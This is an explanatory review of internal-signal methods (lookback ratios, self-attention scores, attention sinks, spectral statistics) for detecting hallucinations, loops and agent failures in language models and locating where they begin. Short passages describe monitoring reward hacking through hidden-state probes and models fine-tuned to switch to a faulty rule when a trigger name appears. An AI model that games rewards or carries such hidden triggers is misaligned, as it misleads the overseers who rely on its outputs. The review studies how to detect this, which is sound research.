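# Internal signals for detecting abnormal text generation in language models and locating where it begins

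## How a language model generates text, and what counts as abnormal

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of this text is bad, such as an invented citation or a paragraph that repeats until the length limit stops it. A reader sees only the text, but the computer running the model also holds intermediate results for every token. These are mainly the attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and the vectors that represent each token inside the network. An *internal signal* is a number computed from these weights or vectors. Research on internal signals aims to distinguish normal generations from abnormal ones and to find the token, step or layer where an abnormal one begins. Both aims depend on how "normal" is defined.

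### One token's path through the network

Almost every widely used language model is a transformer, a network built as a stack of similar layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual "decoder-only" kind, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", the model first retrieves a stored vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then adds another vector to it, and the result is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so it produces about 131,000 numbers for a single token and about 65 million for a 500-token answer. Any detection method has to reduce these to far fewer numbers.

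Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from other tokens. For the token at position i, a head multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to get a query vector. It multiplies the hidden states at position i and at every earlier position by another learned matrix to get key vectors. The attention weight from position i to position j is then

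a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ query(i) · key(j) / √d ]

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. The head uses these weights to form a weighted sum of transformed hidden states (the value vectors), and the layer adds the result to the hidden state at position i. The rest of the layer's contribution comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

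The weights of one head make up its *attention matrix*. For the three tokens "Paris is in", with invented numbers, it might look like this:

| from ↓ to → | Paris | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| in | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every row sums to 1, and the upper right is empty because no token can draw on later ones. Each row shows where one token's information comes from, and each column shows how much attention one token receives, which is a lot for "Paris" here. Only the last position can draw on the whole text so far, so its hidden state is a natural place to take a measurement.

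After the final layer, another learned matrix converts the last position's hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" might get 0.9. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities or, in greedy decoding, takes the most probable one. The scores can be divided by a number called the temperature before the softmax. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the leading tokens, which brings random sampling closer to greedy decoding. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out the distribution is, and it is zero when one token has all the probability.

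The chosen token joins the text and the calculation runs again. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it.

### What an observer can see

An *output-only monitor* uses only the generated text. A *probability monitor* also uses the probability the model gave each token. An observer with access to the internals can also compute on hidden states and attention matrices. Anyone with the model's weights can recompute all of these, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks weight access strictly above access to log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), and that above access to text alone. It compares text-only access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to being able to inspect every component as well.

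Auditors use other names for levels of access to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyse its outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of its inner workings, and white-box access as a full view that includes the weights. Grey-box access can mean access to token probabilities, hidden states or both, so knowing that access is grey-box is not enough to tell whether an internal signal is available. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often have only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning included.

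An observer who sees only the text can estimate some of the probabilities by submitting the same context many times and counting how often each next token appears. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) applies this method to services that withhold the probabilities. It requires many queries, because the count has to start again at every position and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes thousands of samples to estimate. Sampling cannot recover the model's hidden states.

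### Failures, anomalies and onsets

A *failure* is a generation that breaks a stated rule, such as a wrong answer or a program that does not pass its tests. An *anomaly* is a generation whose signals differ from those of a stated reference set of normal generations, whether or not anything is wrong with it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an observation x as an anomaly when p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is a threshold so low that normal data rarely fall under it. The review also describes observations that are anomalous only in context, and series that are anomalous even though every point in them is ordinary. In text, a page of digits is normal in long division but anomalous in a letter, and a harmless sentence can become anomalous when it is repeated forty times.

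For a language model, p⁺ is unknown, so a sample of generations has to be used in its place. The choice of sample determines which text will look abnormal.

Two tasks follow from these definitions. The first is recognising a known failure. For this, a researcher collects generations labelled as failing or normal and trains a *probe*, a small classifier that takes internal signals as input. The usual probe is logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies this approach to reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the job as intended. The study fine-tunes one version of a model on reward-hacking examples and another on ordinary instructions, records hidden states while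 each generates, and trains a classifier on the difference.

A detector that measures departure from a reference set needs no examples of failure. The one in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) is built from safe prompts alone. It finds the direction along which their hidden states vary most and scores a new prompt by the angle between its hidden state and that direction. Ruff and colleagues explain that most anomaly detection works without labelled anomalies because they are scarce and the few available seldom cover all the ways things go wrong. However, a departure from the reference set may be harmless, and the detector becomes outdated when normal use changes.

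Most of the evidence on language models concerns one kind of failure, *hallucination*, which is a generated statement that is false or that the supplied source does not support. A summary can be unsupported but true if it adds a correct date missing from the source article, or supported but false if it copies the article's mistake. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first meant text not grounded in the input and later also covered fluent statements that are wrong about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between "faithfulness" and "factuality" hallucinations, and finds that the field has no agreed classification scheme.

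A detection score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the text was labelled, because the same detector could do well under one labelling rule and badly under another. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) had a language model compare each answer with a reference answer and checked some of the verdicts by hand. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) used RAGTruth, a collection of generated responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinated spans.

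*Drift* is a change, within one generation or conversation, from normal behaviour to a specified kind of failure, and the *onset* is the first token or step of the failure. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) measured drift in biographies by Llama 2 and other models of that period. They labelled the facts in each biography, in order, as supported or unsupported, and tried every place to cut the list in two that left a minimum number of facts on each side. For each cut, they averaged the share of supported facts before it and the share of unsupported facts after it. The highest average is the drift score, and the cut that produces it is the "drift point". Biographies by the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.78 on average. Choosing the best cut raises the score of any list, even a shuffled one, so statistical significance is better evidence of drift than the score alone.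 The score was significant in over 40% of the biographies. In 37% of them, the drift point lay within the first tenth of the facts.

A drift point can come after the first error. In Spataru and colleagues' example, the best cut falls after the eighth fact, and seven of the eight facts before it (88%) are supported, so the biography contained an error before it "drifted". Itkin instead defines the onset as the first hallucinated token, θ = min{t : yₜ = 1}, where yₜ is the annotator's label for token t.

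### Scoring a detector

Most studies grade a detector by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal cases score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If failures tend to be longer than normal responses, a detector can get a high AUROC from length alone. *Length-controlled AUROC* prevents this by comparing only responses of similar length.

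Anyone who wants to use the detector must also pick a threshold for the alarm. *Recall* is the share of failures that set it off, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that do. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real. It depends on the detector and also on how common failures are. If π is the proportion of failures, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

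If 100 of 10,000 answers (1%) are failures, a detector with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 98 of the failures and 495 of the 9,900 normal answers. Only 98 of its 593 alarms, about one in six, are real. This is a good detector by the usual standard, since any detector with that recall and false-alarm rate has an AUROC of at least 0.93. For half its alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

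This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because failures are common in them. In the RAGTruth test set that Itkin used, 943 of 2,700 responses contain a hallucination, so the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 91%.

Whether false alarms are counted per token or per response matters as much. A detector that runs during generation can raise a false alarm at every token. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token and independent errors, about 70% of clean 120-token responses would set off at least one alarm. Itkin calculates that holding false alarms to 1% of responses of that length requires a per-token rate near one in ten thousand. For this kind of monitoring, he replaces AUROC with the average run length (the mean number of clean tokens before a false alarm) and the detection delay (the number of tokens between onset and alarm).

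### Four hard cases

A correct answer that the model reached in an unusual way is an anomaly but not a failure. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built such cases in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like "Bob". They then fitted detectors to easy Alice questions and tested them on harder questions of both kinds. The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer by luck, and the answer text then doesn't show which method the model used. On those questions, a detector that measured how far hidden states lay from the Alice reference set still separated Bob from Alice, with an average AUROC of 0.83 for Mistral 7B and 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. Where the two answers differed, the figures were 0.79 and 0.71.

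Some of this may come from the name in the prompt rather than the faulty rule, since detection got harder on most tasks when the researchers used a wider range of names. Either way, these answers have no onset, because no failure occurs. An alarm here is false if the goal is to catch wrong answers, but correct if the goal is to catch unsound methods.

The opposite case is an error that the model makes fluently and every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all mean the same thing. They tested standard detectors on these errors and on errors that varied between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROCs were:

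| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Such a self-consistent error is a failure, but whether it counts as an anomaly depends on the signal. Agreement between samples cannot distinguish it from a correct answer, while the hidden states still carry some trace of it. The error begins at the first token of the wrong answer, but a monitor that relies on samples diverging will not detect it there. Tan and colleagues also compared models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that vary between samples became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors held steady or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%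 of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong.

When a model adopts a wrong plan early, the visible damage can appear well after the onset, sometimes dozens of steps later. This happens mostly with agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as reading files and running code. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) attributes the failure to the step that first introduced the flawed strategy, however many later steps repeat it. *ReCast* (2026) defines the root cause counterfactually, as the earliest step where correcting the action and re-running from that point turns failure into success. If the agent samples its actions, a single successful re-run is weak evidence, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try without any correction.

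In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent repeatedly from many points along each run, and estimated V(hₜ), the probability of success given the history h after t steps. In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at 0. The decisive step is the one with the largest fall in V. They call the first statistically significant fall the onset. The point of no return is the first step from which V stays below 0.15, with 95% confidence at each step. In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent towards the wrong class, and successes dropped from 9 in 32 restarts to 0 in 32.

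In 47 failed runs, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through. It was usually a routine read; reads made up 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps. Four AI judges saw the transcripts, and only 7 of their 162 labels fell on the decisive step. The wrong plan is therefore a failure whose first step looks normal in the text. Shen and colleagues measured success rates, not internal signals, so we can't tell from their results whether hidden states look unusual at that step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss in the chance of success. The chance fell gradually, so choosing a single onset for such a run is partly a matter of convention.

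A repetition loop is both an anomaly and a failure. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that entropy falls towards zero when a loop sets in, so a probability monitor that treats low confidence as the warning sign would rate the loop as the safest passage in the response. They also found that the hidden states of a repeated phrase become almost identical from one cycle to the next, and that simple classifiers distinguished looping from normal text with AUROCs above 0.99.

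*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower change, in which the probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop and grow more lopsided as the text repeats. The two accounts may differ only in how far into the loop the measurements begin. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their hidden states and found that the model circled among the same few groups, in different words, well before it repeated itself verbatim. If the failure is defined as a lack of progress, it begins when this circling starts; if it is defined as repetition, it begins later, at the first verbatim repeat.

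Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if it contains the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 text units) at least 20 times. This rule is suited to sorting finished responses, because a monitor that relied on it couldn't flag a loop until the twentieth repetition. By this measure, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy answers to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the larger model that had supplied its training examples. A reference set drawn at random from the small model's greedy answers would therefore contain loops in about 30% of its responses, and a detector fitted to that set could well classify new loops as normal.

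## Attention features: where the model looks while it writes

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so it produces 1,024 attention matrices for every response. Most attention-based detectors reduce each matrix to a few numbers that measure how much attention goes to the supplied text, from each token to itself, or from the other tokens to a single token.

### Reducing a matrix to a number

The matrix for "Paris is in" has rows (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Suppose the user supplied "Paris" and the model wrote "is in".

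The *lookback ratio* compares attention to the supplied context with attention to the model's own text. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, defined it with two averages. If there are N context tokens and n generated tokens so far, and i is the latest position, then for each head

C = (1/N) × the sum of a(i, j) over the context tokens

G = (1/n) × the sum of a(i, j) over the generated tokens

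lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

At "in", C is 0.6 and G is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, so the ratio is 0.75. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5, however long the context and the generated text are. Because C and G are averages per token, the ratio differs from the share of attention that goes to the context. A head that gives half its attention to a 1,000-token article and half to 50 generated tokens has a ratio of just under 0.05. Later papers do not all use this formula. Binkowski and colleagues, for example, put G in the numerator, so a high value means little attention to the context.

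The *self-attention score* is the average logarithm of the weight each token gives to itself:

self-attention score = (1/T) × the sum of log a(i, i) over all T tokens

The diagonal of the example matrix holds 1, 0.3 and 0.3, so the score is (0 − 1.20 − 1.20)/3 = −0.80. In *LLM-Check*, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) derived this score from the determinant of the matrix, which equals the product of the diagonal entries because everything above the diagonal is zero. They combine the scores of all heads in a layer.

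The *sink score* of token j is the average attention it receives from itself and the tokens after it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, define it as

s(j) = [a(j, j) + a(j+1, j) + … + a(T, j)] / (T − j + 1)

"Paris" scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3 = 0.767, "is" scores (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, and "in" scores 0.3. Binkowski and colleagues write the divisor as T − j, which gives the same results if you count tokens from 0.

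A token's lookback ratio and its attention to itself are fixed once the model has processed it, but its sink score keeps changing as the text grows. For example, the sink score of "Paris" was 0.85 after two tokens and 0.767 after three.

### Attention to the source

Chuang and colleagues expected a model to pay less attention to the supplied text when it writes something that the text does not support. They had Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. In a check on 70 summaries, its verdicts agreed with human ones 97% of the time. About half of the summaries and a third of the answers contained a hallucination. The researchers averaged each head's lookback ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the resulting 1,024 numbers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of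 classifier on hidden states. These are the AUROCs for detectors trained on the question-answering data:

| Text to classify | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Hidden states, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passages | Questions | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Marked passages | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 8-token windows | Questions | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 8-token windows | Summaries | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The marked passages make the task easier because each one is either wholly supported or wholly unsupported. A monitor running during generation has no such marks, so the results for windows are a better guide to its accuracy. On windows, the lookback detector's score fell from 0.87 to 0.66 when the task changed from questions to summaries. It still did better than the hidden-state classifier, which had fitted the original task more closely. When the task changed from summaries to questions, the hidden-state classifier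 did slightly better on marked passages (0.85 against 0.82).

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to steer generation. The model wrote eight candidates for each 8-token chunk, and the program kept the one with the best score. On a different set of news summaries, the share of correct summaries rose from 49% to 59%.

The useful heads are in different places in different models. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback values of heads in matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. In one position, the head was near its maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. A detector trained on one model therefore cannot simply read the same heads in another. Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the heads of Llama 2 13B to those of the 7B model. A detector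 trained on the 7B model's answers then reached 0.74 on the larger model's summaries, compared with 0.84 for one trained on the larger model itself. Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead built a neural network whose output does not depend on the order of heads within a layer. On models it had not seen in training, it beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUROC points.

Attention to the source is most informative when the answer is supposed to come from the source. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested six models on two kinds of error: answers that contradict or go beyond the supplied text, and answers that are wrong because the model lacks the knowledge. Their attention measure updates a running confidence at each token:

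c(t) = α p(t) + (1 − α) A(t) c(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the token's probability, A(t) is an attention value, and α sets the balance between them. An earlier method, RAUQ, used attention to the preceding token for A(t), because in some heads this attention drops when the model makes an error. Hajji and colleagues also tried the average attention to the input tokens. That version was better suited to detecting answers that conflict with the input, while disagreement among sampled answers was better suited to detecting gaps in knowledge. Because the formula includes token probabilities, the result doesn't show how well attention works alone.

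*Topological divergence* also measures how closely a response is tied to its prompt. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) treats tokens as points and sets the distance between two of them to 1 minus the attention weight. The divergence is the smallest total length of links needed to connect every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. In the example, the distances are 0.3 from "Paris" to "is", 0.4 from "Paris" to "in", and 0.9 from "is" to "in". The two shortest links are enough, so the divergence is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, or 0.35 per response token.

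Their detector averages this figure over at most ten heads, chosen using a small labelled sample. Its AUROC on Mistral 7B was 0.96 for questions about short passages (SQuAD), 0.76 for long answers to search questions (MS MARCO) and 0.60 for news summaries. The same few heads separated hallucinated from supported responses in all three datasets the researchers compared.

### The self-attention score and its sign

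Using the self-attention score requires choosing a layer and a threshold, but not training a classifier. Sriramanan and colleagues tested it on passages in which human annotators had marked errors, and counted a passage as hallucinated if it contained at least one. When Llama 2 7B processed the passages, the score had an AUROC of 0.72 and detected 15% of the hallucinated passages at a 5% false-alarm rate. On summaries from RAGTruth, the AUROC was 0.54 for Llama 2 7B's own text and 0.58 for text from other models.

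Accuracy varied widely between layers, and the reported results come from layer 21 for Llama 2, layer 19 for Vicuna and layer 23 for Llama 3. If those layers were chosen using the test passages, 0.72 is too high. Bazarova and colleagues tried the method on five datasets with two 7B models and got AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.61.

Papers also disagree about whether higher or lower self-attention signals hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues found higher self-attention in hallucinated text. In one example, two versions of an article named different partners in a television production. The average logarithm of the self-attention weights was −5.83 over the false "The National Geographic Channel" and −6.60 over the correct "The Discovery Channel", so the typical weight was about twice as large in the false version. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) also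 associates hallucination with higher scores, but *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats weaker self-attention as the possible sign. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn the direction for each attention head, whereas a fixed threshold requires choosing the direction in advance.

### Attention sinks

In most heads, one token, usually the first in the sequence, receives far more attention than its meaning would explain. This token is called an *attention sink*. Gu and colleagues measured the share of heads in which the first token's sink score exceeded 0.3 over 64 tokens of ordinary text. It was 99% in Llama 3 8B, 97% in Mistral 7B and 77% in the older GPT-2 XL. In Llama 3, it was still 91% when the input was random tokens.

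Sinks form at least partly because softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token holds useful information for it. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a function that lacks this constraint, no sinks formed. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much.

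A sink is therefore not an anomaly in itself. Binkowski and colleagues hypothesize that a model draws on many parts of its input when it answers correctly, but gives more of its attention to a few sinks and relies more on what it learned in training when it hallucinates. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds a similar shift between layers, with early layers mixing information broadly and middle layers limiting mixing through sinks. But this shift occurs in ordinary text, so it doesn't show that hallucinations involve more of it.

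The hypothesis also fits poorly with the results of LLM-Check, by Sriramanan and colleagues. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so a token that gives more attention to sinks will tend to keep less for itself. Under the hypothesis, self-attention should therefore fall in hallucinated text. Binkowski and colleagues describe LLM-Check as finding this fall, but LLM-Check reports a rise.

### What a sink adds to the output

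How much a token adds to a head's output depends on both the attention it receives and the length of its value vector. In the example, "in" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Paris". If the value vector of "Paris" has length 0.1 and the other two have length 1, "Paris" contributes a vector of length 0.06, while "in" itself contributes one of length 0.3. If the value vector of "Paris" instead has length 5, "Paris" contributes a vector of length 3, which dominates the output. The attention matrix, the sink scores and the lookback ratio are the same in both cases. A lookback ratio of 0.75 could therefore mean that the head is using the source or that it is doing almost nothing.

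In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than average, which suggests that this sink is mostly a place to put unused attention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two types of sink in image models. One type has value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The other has vectors of normal length, which add nearly the same information to every position. Setting the short vectors to zero barely changed the model's final representations, but removing the contribution of the other type did change them.

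*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) points out that almost every token attends strongly to the sink, so even a small value vector at the sink shifts all their outputs in the same direction.

### SinkProbe

Binkowski and colleagues turned sink scores into a detector called SinkProbe. For each head, it computes the sink score of every token in the prompt and answer, sorts the scores and keeps the k largest. It then joins the scores from all heads and passes them to a logistic regression. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads, so keeping ten scores from each gives 6,720 numbers. The regression's input doesn't include which tokens the scores belong to.

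The researchers tested SinkProbe on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, using seven datasets of factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 labelled most of the answers, and a program checked the answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers excluded answers that ran past 2,048 tokens or that GPT-4.1 could not verify, so the results provide little evidence about endless repetition. They compared SinkProbe with the untrained self-attention score and with classifiers trained on lookback ratios, self-attention, topological divergence and two sets of eigenvalues, one of which is closely related to the sink score.

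SinkProbe had the highest average AUROC in 23 of the 28 pairings of model and dataset. Its scores ranged from about 0.76 to 0.90, but the median winning margin was only about 1%. The table shows some narrow wins, the largest win and two of the five losses. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over five folds (different splits of the data into training and test sets).

| Model and dataset | SinkProbe | Best rival |
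|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HaluEvalQA | 0.847 ± 0.008 | 0.846 ± 0.009 (topological divergence) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TruthfulQA | 0.785 ± 0.059 | 0.771 ± 0.048 (self-attention) |
| Phi 3.5, TriviaQA | 0.877 ± 0.006 | 0.866 ± 0.006 (topological divergence) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UMWP | 0.879 ± 0.009 | 0.838 ± 0.017 (lookback ratio) |
| Mistral Nemo, GSM8K | 0.811 ± 0.036 | 0.841 ± 0.063 (lookback ratio) |
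| Llama 3.2 3B, UMWP | 0.757 ± 0.017 | 0.809 ± 0.017 (self-attention) |

In about two-thirds of the wins, the margin is smaller than SinkProbe's own standard deviation. Some of the variation comes from small samples. Mistral Nemo, for example, made only 153 errors on GSM8K, or about 31 per fold. All the methods used the same folds, so a small margin could still be consistent from fold to fold, but means and standard deviations cannot show whether it was. SinkProbe also had an advantage over some rivals because the researchers tried nine values of k for each pairing and reported the best result, while the lookback ratio has no such setting to adjust. With margins near 1%, this selection could account for some of the wins. The results are good evidence that sink scores carry information about errors, but weaker evidence that they carry more than the other attention features.

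In some of these comparisons, training matters more than the choice of feature. On TriviaQA with Phi 3.5, the untrained self-attention score, which loses much of the information by averaging over heads, had an AUROC of 0.71. A classifier trained on the same logarithms, with a separate value for each head, reached 0.84.

The largest sink score in a head nearly always belongs to a token in the prompt, typically the marker that opens the sequence. From the third-largest score on, the sinks are increasingly in the answer, particularly in mathematics problems. These smaller sinks seem to matter, because accuracy improved noticeably as k went from 2 to 5. Most of the top sinks are special markers, spaces and punctuation. When Binkowski and colleagues made the regression drop unneeded features, it kept 1% to 4% of the full set, spread over many layers.

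Some of the remaining features had positive weights and others had negative weights, so in some heads a *lower* sink score pointed to hallucination. SinkProbe's accuracy shows that attention patterns differ between right and wrong answers, but it doesn't confirm that attention is more concentrated overall in hallucinations.

To see whether the important sinks affect the computation, Binkowski and colleagues measured the length of the attention output at the tokens that mattered most to the detector. In Llama 3.2 3B, on two datasets, the difference between hallucinated and correct answers tended to be largest in the layers the detector relied on most, though some layers did not follow this pattern. This fits the idea that sinks with large value vectors carry the signal, but the evidence is indirect because the length of the attention output depends on both the attention weights and the value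 vectors.

The finding is also correlational, as Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge. A difficult question could produce both unusual attention and a wrong answer without one causing the other. Sink scores also vary with the length of the text. The researchers suggest testing whether disabling particular heads, or discouraging sinks during training, makes hallucinations rarer.

Another limit is that all four models form strong sinks. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports much smaller sinks in models with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output directly. A detector built on sink scores might work less well on those models.

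### A second test, and the cost

Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, tested similar features by running one model over another model's finished answer. A small Qwen3 model processed the source, the question and the answer, and a classifier used the Qwen3 model's internal signals to predict whether the source supported the answer. The study covered three datasets and four model sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1.

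With both types of signal compressed to 64 numbers, sink scores had a higher F1 than hidden states in 8 of the 12 combinations, though most differences were small. Combining them helped most on the HaluBench dataset, where the largest reader's F1 rose from 0.74 with hidden states alone to 0.79. Sink features therefore work outside the setting in which Binkowski and colleagues developed them, and adding them to hidden states improves results in at least some cases.

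Computing attention features for long texts used to take a lot of memory. At 4,000 tokens, the attention matrices of a single 32-head layer take up about a gigabyte. FlashAttention, a standard fast way of computing attention, works through each matrix in small blocks and never stores all of it. Volodichev and colleagues modified it to collect the features as it processes each block.

The lookback ratio takes little compute to collect, because the program can add up the unnormalised weights in a row and divide by the row's total at the end. A sink score combines many rows, each with its own total, so the program needs a second pass through the scores. Extracting the statistics for five published detectors, including SinkProbe, added 16% to the time Qwen3 8B took to process 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000 tokens. This implementation works only on complete responses, so it cannot yet extract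 the features while a model is writing.

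## Spectral statistics of attention and hidden states

A sink score depends on one column of an attention matrix, and a lookback ratio depends on one row. Spectral statistics summarise a whole matrix by its eigenvalues or singular values, so they could in principle reveal patterns that involve many tokens, such as a weak connection between two halves of a text. However, LapEigvals, a widely cited method of this kind, computes little more than sink scores. Other methods use more of the spectrum, and some of them separate errors from normal text. The most striking result among them is a detector that caught 213 of 217 faulty tool calls, but its threshold flags nine in ten of all calls.

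### Attention as a graph

To treat an attention matrix as a graph, make each token a node and each attention weight a link. The links have a direction, since "in" attends to "Paris" but "Paris" cannot attend to "in". Many methods remove the direction by averaging the two weights between each pair of tokens:

w(i, j) = [a(i, j) + a(j, i)] / 2

In the "Paris is in" example, this gives a link of 0.35 between "Paris" and "is", 0.3 between "Paris" and "in", and 0.05 between "is" and "in".

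The *graph Laplacian* is L = D − W, where W is the table of links and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each token's total. A token's link to itself appears in both and cancels out. For the example, L is

| | Paris | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.65 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| is | −0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| in | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.35 |

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v, called an eigenvector, satisfies Lv = λv. The eigenvector assigns one number to each token. The eigenvalues here are 0, 0.42 and 0.98. A symmetric Laplacian like this one has no negative eigenvalues and has one zero eigenvalue for each separate piece of the graph. If "in" attended only to itself, it would be a separate piece, and the eigenvalues would be 0, 0 and 0.7.

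The second-smallest eigenvalue, called the *Fiedler value*, is close to zero when the graph is nearly split into two groups of tokens. Little information can pass between the groups, so the graph has a bottleneck.

### LapEigvals and the sink score

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that bottlenecks of this kind accompany hallucinations. Their method, LapEigvals, also subtracts an attention matrix from a diagonal matrix, but it keeps the direction of the links. It uses the attention matrix A itself, and each diagonal entry of D is a token's sink score, the average of a column of A:

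L = D − A

The matrix A has only zeros above its diagonal, so L does too. The eigenvalues of such a triangular matrix are simply its diagonal entries:

λ(j) = sink score of token j − attention of token j to itself

| Token | Sink score | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.767 | 1 | −0.233 |
| is | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| in | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Binkowski and colleagues pointed out this identity in their later paper on SinkProbe, which drops the subtraction and uses the sink scores alone.

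Each of these eigenvalues belongs to one token and is positive when later tokens give that token more attention, on average, than it gives itself. This differs from the usual meaning of the eigenvalues. Two of them are negative, and the zero belongs to the last token, whose eigenvalue is always zero because no other token attends to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1 and its eigenvalue can never be positive, even though it is usually the strongest sink.

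The eigenvalues also cannot reveal a bottleneck, because they depend only on the diagonal of A and its column totals. Two heads can have the same diagonal and column totals even when the attention each token receives comes from different tokens. One head could therefore connect the two halves of a text much better than the other and still have the same eigenvalues.

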